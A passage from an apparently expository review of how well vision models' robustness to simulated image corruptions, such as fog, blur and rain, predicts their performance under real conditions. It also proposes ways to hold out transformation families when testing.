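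Testers also cannot assume that a model will recognise that a picture is degraded. *Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models* (Udandarao et al., 2024) tested whether 39 models could identify 27 kinds of picture, including altered ones, and found that scaling alone did not produce this skill. Fine-tuning on captions that named the kind of picture improved the results considerably. A car may need this skill to tell fog from a dirty lens, even if it can find pedestrians in both.

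### How people and models compare on the new distortions

If all recent progress came from practice on web pictures, models should still do badly on distortions that are rare there. To see whether they do, Li and colleagues collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory. Each participant saw 600 pictures for 2.5 seconds each and chose one of the 16 categories. The warm-up used different distortions, so that nobody could practise on those in the test. Accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the five strengths, was:

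| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best model beat the best person on four distortions and nearly matched them on a fifth. One model, EVA-02, beat the average person on all six and scored 66.8% overall, compared with 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the newer models cope better with unfamiliar images, as well as corruptions that are common online. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, reached 47.1%, so a fairly good score did not require pretraining on captioned web pictures.

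The models do not seem to recognise objects as people do. Stickers cover between 66% and 92% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect the models then rely on what remains of the background. The background may help identify a fish in a photograph but not a pedestrian, who can appear against almost any background. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's, so we can't assume the models will succeed wherever a person would.

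Training may have exposed some models to a form of occlusion. Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture, much like the stickers test, and trains the network to predict what is missing. Of the 16 main models, the four trained this way had the four highest scores on stickers, between 34.6% and 53.4%, while none of the others exceeded 24.6%. But two of those four, both from the BEiT family, had the lowest scores on geometric shapes, at under 12%, so training on hidden patches did not help them with every kind of obstruction.

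## Whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to real conditions

Most of the tests described so far replace one set of artificial distortions with another. A carmaker worried about real fog could test several finished detectors in simulated fog and buy the one with the fewest errors, which makes sense if errors in simulated fog predict errors in real fog. Or it could add simulated fog to the training data, which makes sense if this training reduces errors in real fog. Either assumption can be true without the other. A team that both trains and tests on simulated fog needs a stronger assumption, that the test still predicts errors in real fog among detectors trained on simulated fog.

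### Allowing for accuracy on ordinary images

Good classifiers tend to do well on all kinds of images. Across many models, scores on artificial corruptions and on difficult real photographs will therefore rise together, even if handling corruptions has nothing to do with handling real conditions. To remove this effect, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define "effective robustness". They take standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special attempt at robustness, and fit a curve that predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on the ordinary one. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy minus this prediction:

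ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) and acc₂(f) are model f's accuracies on ordinary and shifted test images, and β is the fitted curve. The curve becomes a straight line when each accuracy a is converted to log(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A standard model typically has an effective robustness of about zero, however accurate it is.

Effective robustness can rise while a model gets worse. Taori and colleagues therefore add "relative robustness", which compares a model f′ with the model f that it was derived from:

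τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose that standard models with 70% accuracy on ordinary images score 58% on shifted ones, and that those with 80% score 70%. The curve predicts about 65% on shifted images for a model with 76% accuracy on ordinary images. A team trains such a model on noise, and it then scores 73% on ordinary images and 64% on shifted ones. The curve predicts 61.5% for a model with 73% accuracy, so the effective robustness is +2.5 points, but the relative robustness is −1 point. The new model's accuracy drops less under the shift, but it is less accurate than the original model on both kinds of image.

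Something similar happens with adversarially trained networks, which learn from images that an attack has altered slightly to cause errors. Taori and colleagues tested them on runs of video frames that look almost alike to people and scored each network on the worst frame in each run, which comes close to an invariance test on real footage. On one of the two video collections, the adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning that they did better on the worst frames than their low accuracy would predict. But those based on ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning that an ordinary ResNet-50 was still right more often on those frames.

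### Corruption scores and newly collected photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 78 standard ones, under 213 conditions. Seven of these were natural shifts, meaning test sets of unmodified images. One of the seven was ImageNetV2, a new test set that Recht and colleagues collected by following ImageNet's original procedure.

Among the non-standard models, the Pearson correlation between effective robustness on image corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. The correlation between effective robustness to adversarial attacks and on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relation. Squaring 0.24 gives about 0.06, so robustness to corruptions accounted for only about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2's new photographs. Comparisons with the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

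However, there was very little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict. The standard models' accuracy on ordinary images predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00, rounded). Even the clearest exceptions, a few models trained on far more data, exceeded the predicted accuracy by only one or two percentage points. When differences are this small, chance variation between test images can hide a real relation.

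ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, not photographs taken in fog or rain. The low correlation is strong evidence against using an average corruption score to measure general robustness, but only weak evidence on whether simulated fog predicts performance in real fog, because the study had no test set of real fog. Taori and colleagues say that their results for averages don't rule out a link between a specific corruption and a specific natural shift.

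### Street scenes in real bad weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, looked for such links in driving. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the middle strength, to the Cityscapes validation images. They then tested the same models on ACDC, a collection of street scenes that includes real fog, rain, snow and night. Both scores were mean intersection over union. The correlations across models were:

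| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions, and even that researchers need not capture real images of them. Their own results for fog and night contradict this. A model that scores one standard deviation above average in simulated fog would, on average, score only about a third of a standard deviation above average in real fog.

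The two weak results have plausible explanations. ImageNet-C's fog lays a cloudy texture over the whole picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. The brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it doesn't simulate the darkness of night.

The small number of models also makes these figures uncertain. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) for Cityscapes. If we treat these as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. The true intervals are probably wider, since many of the models are closely related. The data therefore support a strong link for snow, but the strength of the link for fog is very uncertain.

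A bigger problem is that the study correlates raw scores without adjusting for accuracy on clean images. Its models range from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023), and newer models tend to be better at everything. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, covers 76 segmentation models and repeats the comparison with ACDC, again without this adjustment. Its summary lists a strong positive correlation between clean performance and performance under corruption.

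How much this matters depends on figures that neither paper gives for ACDC. With x as the corruption score, y as the ACDC score and z as the clean score, the correlation that remains after allowing for clean performance is

r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

If the clean score correlated at 0.6 with each of the other two, the overall figure of 0.759 would fall only to 0.62. If it correlated at 0.85 with each, the figure would fall to 0.13, no better than Taori and colleagues found. Anyone with the models' three scores could calculate the actual value in minutes. Until someone does, 0.759 is best read as an upper estimate of what the corruptions add to a clean test.

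The paper by Agnihotri and colleagues doesn't describe the augmentations used to train its models. Developers often vary brightness at random in training. If they did so here, the models were trained on one of the test corruptions, which could have reduced the differences between their scores on it and weakened its correlation with performance at night. The study also can't show whether the high correlation for snow would hold among models trained on simulated snow, because it doesn't separate models by the augmentations used in training.

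### Choosing corruptions that predict better

Some sets of corruptions may predict real performance better than ImageNet-C does. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) took 40 corruptions and gave each pair an overlapping score, which measures how far training on one corruption helps with the other. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture.

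To check the categories, they measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. The losses under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different ones. A model's score on one type of blur therefore predicts its score on another fairly well, but barely predicts its score on colour changes.

The researchers then drew thousands of random benchmarks from the 40 corruptions. For each one, they correlated the models' average loss of accuracy with their loss on five collections of real images: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them), ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings), and two collections of drawings and other artworks. The average correlations were:

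| Corruptions in the benchmark | Categories covered | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.748 |

Covering more categories helped, as did including more corruptions from each and balancing them across categories. When the researchers kept 12 corruptions from all six categories but drew them more and more unevenly, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. The two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, averaged 0.702 and 0.650. ImageNet-P is scored by flip rate, which is similar to the violation rate, so even a test that only counts changed predictions had some predictive value across these models.

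On ImageNetV2, however, the two existing benchmarks had higher correlations (0.857 and 0.920) than the balanced sets of 18 (0.785). Laugros and colleagues do not explain why.

It also seems to contradict the correlation of 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for the same collection. The studies used different models and corruptions, but their results most likely differ because they measured different things. Laugros and colleagues use the drop in accuracy from ordinary to shifted images. On ImageNetV2, accuracy on ordinary images predicts this drop almost perfectly, at least for standard models. Any corruption benchmark on which more accurate models also lose less accuracy will therefore correlate strongly with the drop. Taori and colleagues use effective robustness, which removes this shared component and leaves little correlation.

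Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that comparing drops in accuracy requires models with similar accuracy on ordinary images. They say theirs qualify, which is hard to accept because the set runs from a ResNet-18 to a much larger ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a huge collection of extra images. The gains from selecting corruptions better are probably real, since every benchmark in the comparison was tested on the same 21 models, but they are modest, and the absolute correlations are likely too high. None of the five image collections was designed to test performance in bad weather.

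### Why a prediction can fail after training

Suppose that four detectors, none of which trained on fog, miss the following shares of pedestrians (the numbers are invented):

| Detector | Missed in simulated fog | Missed in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 28% |
| B | 30% | 36% |
| C | 40% | 44% |
| D | 50% | 52% |

Miss rates in simulated and real fog are perfectly correlated. For each of these detectors, the rate in real fog is 0.8 times the rate in simulated fog, plus 12 percentage points. The simulation works so well because both rates depend on the same thing, perhaps how well each detector copes with low contrast.

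Now the team trains detector C on simulated fog. Its misses in the simulation fall from 40% to 15%, partly because it uses low contrast better and partly because it has learned the simulation's cloud texture. Only the better use of contrast helps in real fog, where its misses fall from 44% to 41%, while the old formula predicts 24%. A buyer who relied on the simulation would prefer the retrained C to A, even though C misses far more pedestrians in real fog.

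The original correlation was valid for detectors whose simulation scores reflected a general ability, but training on the simulation added another way to score well. If the team trained all four detectors on it, the simulation might still rank them correctly, provided they all learned the texture equally well. But all four might then miss around 15%, leaving hardly any difference to rank.

Taori and colleagues checked each artificial corruption separately and found that none consistently predicted results on all the natural shifts. A few did better than others, and models' results under changed brightness or Gaussian blur correlated relatively well with their results on newly collected data sets. Yet models trained with brightness changes or Gaussian blur had no substantial effective robustness on those data sets, and the researchers conclude that the link is "not necessarily causal". A corruption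 can therefore be a useful test for models that weren't trained on it, even if training on it does little to improve robustness to natural shifts. The finding concerns only the models that were available and natural shifts with no particular connection to blur, so it doesn't rule out that training on blur helps in other cases.

### Simulated blur and real blur

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, provide a closer match between the artificial and the real condition. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry", and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They then compared networks' errors on these photographs with their errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs. All the networks below are versions of ResNet-50, and the figures are error rates in per cent, with gains in percentage points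 over the ordinary version:

| Network | Simulated blur | Real blur | Gain, simulated | Gain, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 58.7 | | |
| With self-attention | 62 | 56.5 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 59 | 54.8 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Trained on speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Trained on restyled photographs | 61 | 56.7 | 4 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 11 | 4.3 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 10 | 4.5 |
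| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45 | 51.7 | 20 | 7.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 74 | 71.6 | −9 | −12.9 |

Self-attention is a change of design that helps a network relate distant parts of a picture.

Every method that helped with simulated blur also helped with real blur, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix did best on both. Better general accuracy can't explain the combination's 7-point gain, since its error on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 24.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 23.9%. This is good evidence that training on artificially altered images can produce real-world robustness.

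But the gains shrink on real blur, where AugMix, DeepAugment and their combination kept between 35% and 45% of their improvement. Without the adversarially trained network, the correlation between error rates on simulated and real blur is about 0.96, yet each percentage point of improvement on simulated blur goes with only about a third of a point on real blur. A high correlation means that the data points lie close to a line, whatever its slope, so a team can't assume it will get the full gain in use.

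How much of a gain carries over to real blur also depends on the type of improvement. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k and self-attention, which involve no altered images, kept about two-thirds or more of their gains. AugMix beat the pretrained network by 5 points on simulated blur but by only 0.4 on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, a difference of a point or two between networks could be chance, and the smaller gains are too uncertain to compare. Still, a team choosing between these two networks by their simulated blur scores would greatly overestimate AugMix's advantage.

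The networks had not trained on the test's blurs, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the augmentations of AugMix and DeepAugment are disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions. But Mintun and colleagues pointed out that blended copies of a shifted image can resemble motion blur. AugMix had its largest gain on that corruption, where its error fell by 15 points, compared with 8 on frosted-glass blur. A network trained on the test's own blur program would presumably show an even larger gap between simulated and real gains.

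### Renditions, shop fronts and clothes

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested augmentation on real changes that have no counterpart in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, embroidery, toys and graffiti. The ordinary ResNet-50 got 63.9% of these wrong, while the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix got 53.2% wrong. On plain photographs of the same classes, their error rates were almost equal, at 7.9% and 8.0%. Taori and colleagues confirmed the benefit with their own measure, effective robustness, which was 11.2 points for the combined method on ImageNet-R.

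Taori and colleagues had described most robustness methods as bringing little or no benefit on natural shifts, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues call their own results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. The two groups agree on the ImageNet-R results but disagree about which real changes should count as typical.

Two further experiments gave much less encouraging results. In one, networks sorted Google Street View photographs of shop fronts into 20 kinds of business, after training on recent pictures from the United States, Canada and Mexico. In the other, networks identified items of clothing in test sets that varied the item's size, how much of it was hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom.

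| Test | Ordinary | Restyled photographs | DeepAugment | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop fronts, same region (error) | 27.2 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 26.6 |
| Shop fronts, France (error) | 56.7 | 59.3 | 59.1 | 55.4 |
| Clothes, same conditions (precision) | 77.6 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| Clothes, average of eight changes (precision) | 55.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 57.3 |

Every network's error rate on shop fronts roughly doubled in France. AugMix lowered the error rate there by 1.3 points compared with the ordinary network, while DeepAugment, one of the best methods on real blur, raised it by 2.4 points. On clothes, where the figures are mean average precision (higher is better), all three methods helped under the changed conditions but helped slightly more under the original ones, so they did not narrow the gap.

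A large gain on artificial noise can overstate how robust a network is to other changes. Training on speckle noise cut the error on ImageNet-C's shot noise from 82% to 47% of AlexNet's. But it lowered the error by only 1.8 points each on real blurry photographs and renditions, and raised it by 0.7 points on French shop fronts.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that diverse augmentation mainly makes networks less dependent on texture. On this account, it should help with blurred images, which lose fine texture, and with paintings, which replace it. But no amount of noise, blur or recolouring would help a network recognise French shops, because they differ from American ones in architecture and design.

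### Training on the condition itself

The clothing experiment includes a small trial of an augmentation that, unlike those discussed so far, deliberately imitates a real test condition. Random Erasure deletes rectangles from training images to imitate objects that hide part of the view. On real photographs in which much of the garment was hidden, it raised precision from 41.2 to 42.6. Training on restyled photographs, which doesn't imitate hidden objects, raised it to 43.2. Random Erasure also raised precision under the original conditions by 1.3 points, so its 1.4-point gain on hidden garments may have had little to do with imitating hidden objects.

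Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues (2024), in *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations*, tried the approach on rain. They added rain to clear-weather driving images with programs based on the physics of rain. These programs used maps of the objects in the scene and the distance to each point, so they could, for example, reflect a car in a wet road. They could also vary properties such as the size and density of the drops. The researchers fine-tuned an existing model on original and altered images mixed in different proportions.

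For object detection, they used Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, with the Zenseact Open Dataset, which has 100,000 driving images from various kinds of weather. For segmentation, they used DeepLabV3+ with Cityscapes for clear scenes and ACDC for real rain. They measured performance against a baseline model on real rainy images held out from training, so learning the peculiarities of the rain program would not have been enough to improve the result.

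Hammam and colleagues report improvements in both detection and segmentation, but the best way of training depended on the model and the data. They warn that some augmentations may have little effect or even reduce performance, and that finding a good strategy was harder than one might think. A developer therefore can't assume that a rain program that helped one detector will help the next. Anyone repeating the experiment would also need to fine-tune a copy of the model for just as long on the original images alone, because part of any gain might come from the extra training.

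The study also found that "rain" is a vague label. Some images tagged as rainy showed a downpour, while others showed only a wet road after the rain had stopped. The researchers relabelled some of these images by features such as drops on the windscreen, cloud colour and the wetness of the road. A model could improve on wet roads but not in a downpour, and a single score for rain would not show the difference.

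These results are more useful than those of *DeepTest*, which did not separately test its retrained network in real rain. But they cover only one kind of weather, two camera models and one set of rain simulation programs. They are evidence that training on simulated rain can help in real rain. This raises the prior probability that a model trained this way will work in real rain, but it doesn't make a test in the same simulated rain any more informative.

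### Does resemblance explain the differences?

Mintun and colleagues suggested that perceptual similarity to the training images might also determine how far gains carry over to real conditions. If this is right, whether artificial corruptions work depends on how closely the training images resemble the conditions in use.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Methods that alter texture and fine detail helped with real blur and with renditions, which change the same features. They did little for new ordinary photographs, French shop fronts or clothes seen from another angle. But the explanation came after the results, and nobody measured how closely the augmentations resembled the real changes in these experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues' idea that augmentation weakens the reliance on texture could also explain much of the same evidence.

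The street-scene results are harder to reconcile with the proposal if "similar" means that conditions look similar to people. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did, with correlations of 0.680 and 0.349. Artificial snow had the highest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues remark that it looks different from real snow to people. They suggest that frost and real fog may be moderately similar to the models. These results don't refute the proposal, because Mintun and colleagues measured similarity in a network's features and not by eye, but they do count against judging a fog program by whether its pictures look convincing.

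However, these correlations are between models, while the proposal is about what models learn from training. Performance on simulated frost might predict performance in real fog because both depend on how well a model can see through a pale layer over the scene. Training on simulated frost might still teach a model little about fog.

One of the methods in the report by Hammam and colleagues applies a similar idea directly to training. They extract features from inside the model and train a classifier to tell clear weather from a difficult condition such as fog. They then look for augmentations whose features resemble those of the difficult condition, and adjust their settings further. If resemblance in features is what matters, augmentations chosen this way should help more in real fog than those that only look realistic. The images of real fog used to choose them have shaped the training,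 so the team needs other recordings to test the result.

A stricter experiment would train copies of one detector, each with a different fog program, and measure each program's minimal sample distance from photographs of real fog. It would then test whether the closest programs bring the largest gains on separate recordings of real fog. It should also include a program that is close to real fog in the model's features but looks wrong to people, and another that looks right to people but is far from real fog in those features. If the one that looks right helped more, distance in the model's features would be the wrong measure of resemblance.

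## Testing on transformations the model was not trained on

If we learn little when a detector trained on simulated fog passes a test in simulated fog, the test has to include something that the training did not. This could range from new photographs to recordings of real fog, and each choice rules out different explanations for a pass.

### Grades of independence

| What is new in the test | Explanation of a pass that it excludes | What it leaves open |
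|---|---|---|
| Images | The model memorised particular photographs | It learned the program that alters them |
| Parameter values, such as denser fog | The model copes only with the strengths used in training | It learned a texture that the program produces at every strength |
| Families, by name | The model learned only the programs used in training | The new program's images resemble the old ones |
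| Families distant in feature space | The new images resemble the training images, as far as the features can show | The features miss a resemblance, or the developer tuned the model to the test |
| Families kept secret from the developer | The developer tuned the model to the test | The secret family happens to resemble something in the training data |
| Real recordings | The simulation differs from the real condition | Conditions, places and cameras that nobody recorded |

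Testing at new parameter values can reveal that a model has learned very narrowly, as with the digit classifier that was trained only on strong zoom and failed on most ordinary digits. But a fog program may draw the same cloudy texture at every density, so a detector that has learned the texture may pass at densities it was not trained on.

Testing on transformations with different names from the training augmentations gives limited protection against circularity. AugMix shared no named operation with ImageNet-C, yet its gain was two-fifths smaller on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. Testers can try to make the test more distinct from training by choosing corruptions very different from those in a known set, as in ImageNet-C-bar, or distortions that should be rare on the web, as in LAION-C.

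A test can be independent of training in one way but not in another. A family of transformations kept secret from the developer may still closely resemble the developer's augmentations, and a detector tested on real fog may have trained on recordings of real fog from the same roads. To check for resemblance, the assessor needs the developer's list of augmentations, even though the developer must not see the assessor's list.

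Invariance tests also need stricter secrecy than ordinary tests, because the assessor has to withhold the images as well as the annotations. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) published *ACDC*, a set of 4,006 street scenes recorded in real fog, rain, snow or darkness, each with a fair-weather image of the same place. They withheld the annotations of 2,000 scenes, so developers can't train for accuracy on those. But a developer can still train a network to give the same output on both images of a pair, which doesn't require annotations. One method that learns from such pairs, MGCDA, raised a network's mean intersection over union on the test scenes from 43.7 to 48.7 per cent. All the ACDC results below use the same measure.

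### Splitting the transformations

Mintun and colleagues treat robustness as a second learning task in which the transformations are the data, and conclude that the transformations need the usual split into training, validation and test sets. The validation and test transformations should be unlike each other. A team can apply both to the same photographs, because only the transformations have to be new.

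In practice, a team could proceed as follows:

1. List the transformation families and group those that resemble one another, either by their distance in feature space or by how far training on one helps with another.
2. Assign whole groups to training, validation or testing.
3. Choose the augmentations and their strengths by the results on the validation families.
4. Run the test families once, on the finished model.

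Splitting by group matters because results on one family of transformations predict results on related families. If Gaussian noise is in the training set and shot noise is in the test set, the test is nearly circular. Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, which could be split into, for example, three for training, one for validation and two for testing.

The boundaries between such groups are partly a matter of choice. Laugros and colleagues used a standard clustering method and raised the number of groups until the average correlation between the overlap scores of corruptions in the same group passed 0.5. They expect their most mixed category to split up if they added more corruptions. Two fairly similar corruptions can therefore end up in different groups, so the distance from each test family to its nearest training family is also worth checking.

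Holding out a family of transformations can also make the detector worse. If training on simulated fog helps in real fog, a team that reserves simulated fog for testing loses that benefit. The team can instead train on simulated fog, use real recordings to test performance in fog, and hold out patterns of little practical use, such as checkerboards, to test more general robustness. Passing the checkerboard test is some evidence that the model can handle image changes absent from its training, though not that it can handle fog.

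### How little a few families show

Suppose that a tester draws n families at random from all those that matter, and the model passes on every one. If a share q of all the families would make the model fail, the probability that it passes on all n is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is the 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Families tested, all passed | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
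|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the model fails on one of 15 families, the bound rises from 18% to 28%.

Adding ten thousand images does not change these figures, and averages have the same problem. With n families and m images for each, the variance of the average result is roughly

B / n + W / (n m)

where B is the variance between families and W is the variance between images within a family. More images reduce only the second term.

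The results on ImageNet-C-bar show how large the first term can be. AugMix lowered the average error on the benchmark's ten corruptions by 5.3 points, but the effect on individual corruptions ranged from a gain of 25.4 points to a loss of 1.3. If we treat the ten as a random sample, the average gain has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 11.1. For Patch Gaussian, whose average gain was 1.1 points, the interval is −1.0 to 3.2. These intervals are rough because the usual formula doesn't suit ten such uneven values. AugMix's average error varied by only about 0.2 points between training runs. Almost all the uncertainty about how these methods would do on other corruptions comes from the small number of corruptions tested.

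Related families provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. A tester might take three corruptions from each of the six categories of Laugros and colleagues. If the three in each category always passed or failed together, the 18 families would count as six, and the upper bound would be 39% instead of 15%. The correct bound is probably between the two.

The bound also assumes that families are drawn at random, but testers normally pick them by hand. They tend to choose what is easy to program or what an image library already offers, so most tests include blur and noise, while few include a scratched lens or low sun on a wet road. A detector may fail mostly on the conditions that are hard to simulate. Testers may also leave out families they expect the model to fail on. Nobody knows how these choices affect the result, so passing on 15 hand-picked families doesn't justify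 the 18% bound or any other bound.

A team can justify a narrower claim by listing families of transformations before testing and drawing some at random once the model is finished. For example, it might list 60 families absent from training and draw 15. If the model passes on all 15, the team can say with 95% confidence that it would fail on no more than nine of the 60. The result doesn't cover conditions missing from the list, and someone still has to write programs for the families drawn.

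### Leaving out one group at a time

Permanently holding out several groups wastes data when there are only six. Cross-validation, a standard method for small data sets, uses each group for both training and testing. The team trains one model on all the groups except noise and tests it on noise, then trains another on all except blur and tests it on blur, and so on. After six training runs, the team has tested a model on each group that it was not trained on.

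The best precedent comes from language models. Behavioural test suites for these models check particular skills with short, constructed texts, and developers are tempted to train on those texts. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) studied what happens when they do, using a suite of 3,728 texts for testing hate speech detectors. The suite covers 29 "functionalities", such as recognising hate expressed through negation, grouped into 11 classes. Many of the texts target one of seven groups of people. Luz de Araujo and Roth left out each functionality, class or target group in turn, fine-tuned the language model BERT on half of the remaining texts, and tested it on what they had left out.

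Training on the suite significantly improved accuracy on target groups and functionalities that were absent from training. Accuracy on absent classes fell slightly, but not significantly. The improvement was largest for target groups, whose held-out texts use the same sentence templates with another group's name, much as a fog program can produce fog of a new density. The improvement therefore shrank as the held-out texts became less like the training texts.

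The network also learned accidental features of the suite, in which every text with extra spaces between letters is hateful. For a harmless scholarship request typed this way, the probability the network assigned to "not hateful" fell from 98% before the training to 1% after it.

A larger study, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), used invariance tests for training as well as testing. In training, it penalised differences between a network's outputs on an original text and an altered one. One invariance test checks that a sentence's predicted sentiment stays the same when a person's name changes. The test suite also contains labelled texts and "directional" tests, which allow the output to change only in a specified direction.

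They first trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then fine-tuned it on the suite. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the average pass rate on the suite and the accuracy on ordinary reviews. Since they also report the accuracy, we can work back to the pass rate:

| Training on the suite | Combined score | Implied pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 61% |
| All functionalities, tested on new texts | 90.3 | 100% |
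| All except the tested functionality | 86.6 | 91% |
| All except the tested class | 81.0 | 80% |
| All except the tested type of test | 66.0 | 55% |

A developer who held out only texts would have reported a pass rate of almost 100%. On classes absent from training, about half of the improvement remained (19 of 39 percentage points). When training left out a whole type of test, such as all invariance tests, the network did worse than without any training on the suite. Accuracy on ordinary reviews also fell, from 91.7% to 82.3%, but mixing ordinary reviews into the second stage of training kept it at 90.8%.

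Luz de Araujo and Roth tried 24 combinations of training procedure and method, and the results depended on the task. On classes of tests left out of training, 20 combinations significantly beat the network not trained on the test suite in sentiment classification, but only seven did so in paraphrase recognition, and none in answering questions about a passage. A perception team can't assume it would keep half of its own gain on transformations left out of training. It would have to test this on its own detector and transformations.

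Their study also found a case of nearly constant output, which an invariance test can't detect. After fine-tuning on invariance and directional tests, without any labelled texts from the test suite, the sentiment network classified 95% of ordinary reviews as negative, although only 47% were.

The worst group's score is worth reporting alongside the average. Agnihotri and colleagues found that segmentation models' ACDC scores correlated slightly better with their lowest score across 15 artificial corruptions than with their average score. They did not control for clean accuracy in this comparison either.

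### The tested model is not the shipped one

Cross-validation tests six detectors that nobody will use, because a manufacturer would ship a seventh, trained on all six groups. One could object that the results are therefore no evidence about the product.

If five of the six detectors handle the group of transformations they weren't trained on, the network design and training method they share with the shipped detector will probably produce a detector that can handle some unfamiliar transformations. Ordinary cross-validation rests on the same reasoning. The shipped detector was also trained on one more group than any of the tested detectors, which should usually help.

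Training on more transformations doesn't always help with new ones. Training on noise can make a network worse in fog, so a detector trained on all six groups may do worse on some new condition than one trained without noise. Luz de Araujo and Roth found a related problem in the paraphrase task. Swapping the names in "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" preserves the meaning, but swapping them in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes it. A network trained on only one kind of question tended to wrongly give the same answer for the other kind, and did better on that kind when it had trained on neither. A test that leaves out a single family can therefore underestimate a training recipe if a similar-looking family with a different requirement stays in training. For a detector, the two families might be mirroring a car, which leaves its class unchanged, and mirroring an arrow sign, which can reverse its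 meaning.

A design's score on a condition it wasn't trained on is also a poor predictor of its score after training on that condition. Of the four network designs that Sakaridis and colleagues trained both ways, HRNet had the lowest score on ACDC's images of real bad weather after training only on Cityscapes, at 35.3. After training on ACDC, it had the highest, at 75.0. Cross-validation measures how well a design copes with conditions the team didn't foresee, so a team that used it to choose a design could reject the one that would have done best on the conditions it plans to train on.

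The most direct answer to the objection is to keep one or two groups out of all training, including the shipped detector's, and cross-validate on the rest. The team can then test the shipped detector on the permanently held-out groups. Since a good result on only one or two groups could be luck, the cross-validation shows whether that result is typical of the training recipe.

### Training a control model

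A smaller experiment needs only one extra training run. The team trains a control model in the same way as the shipped one but without the tested transformation, then gives both models the same test. If the control also passes, training on the transformation was not necessary to pass. The training recipe may produce robust models in general, or the transformation may be too weak or too similar to the remaining augmentations to be a demanding test. If only the shipped model passes, it does so because it was trained on the transformation, which could mean either real robustness or familiarity with the simulation.

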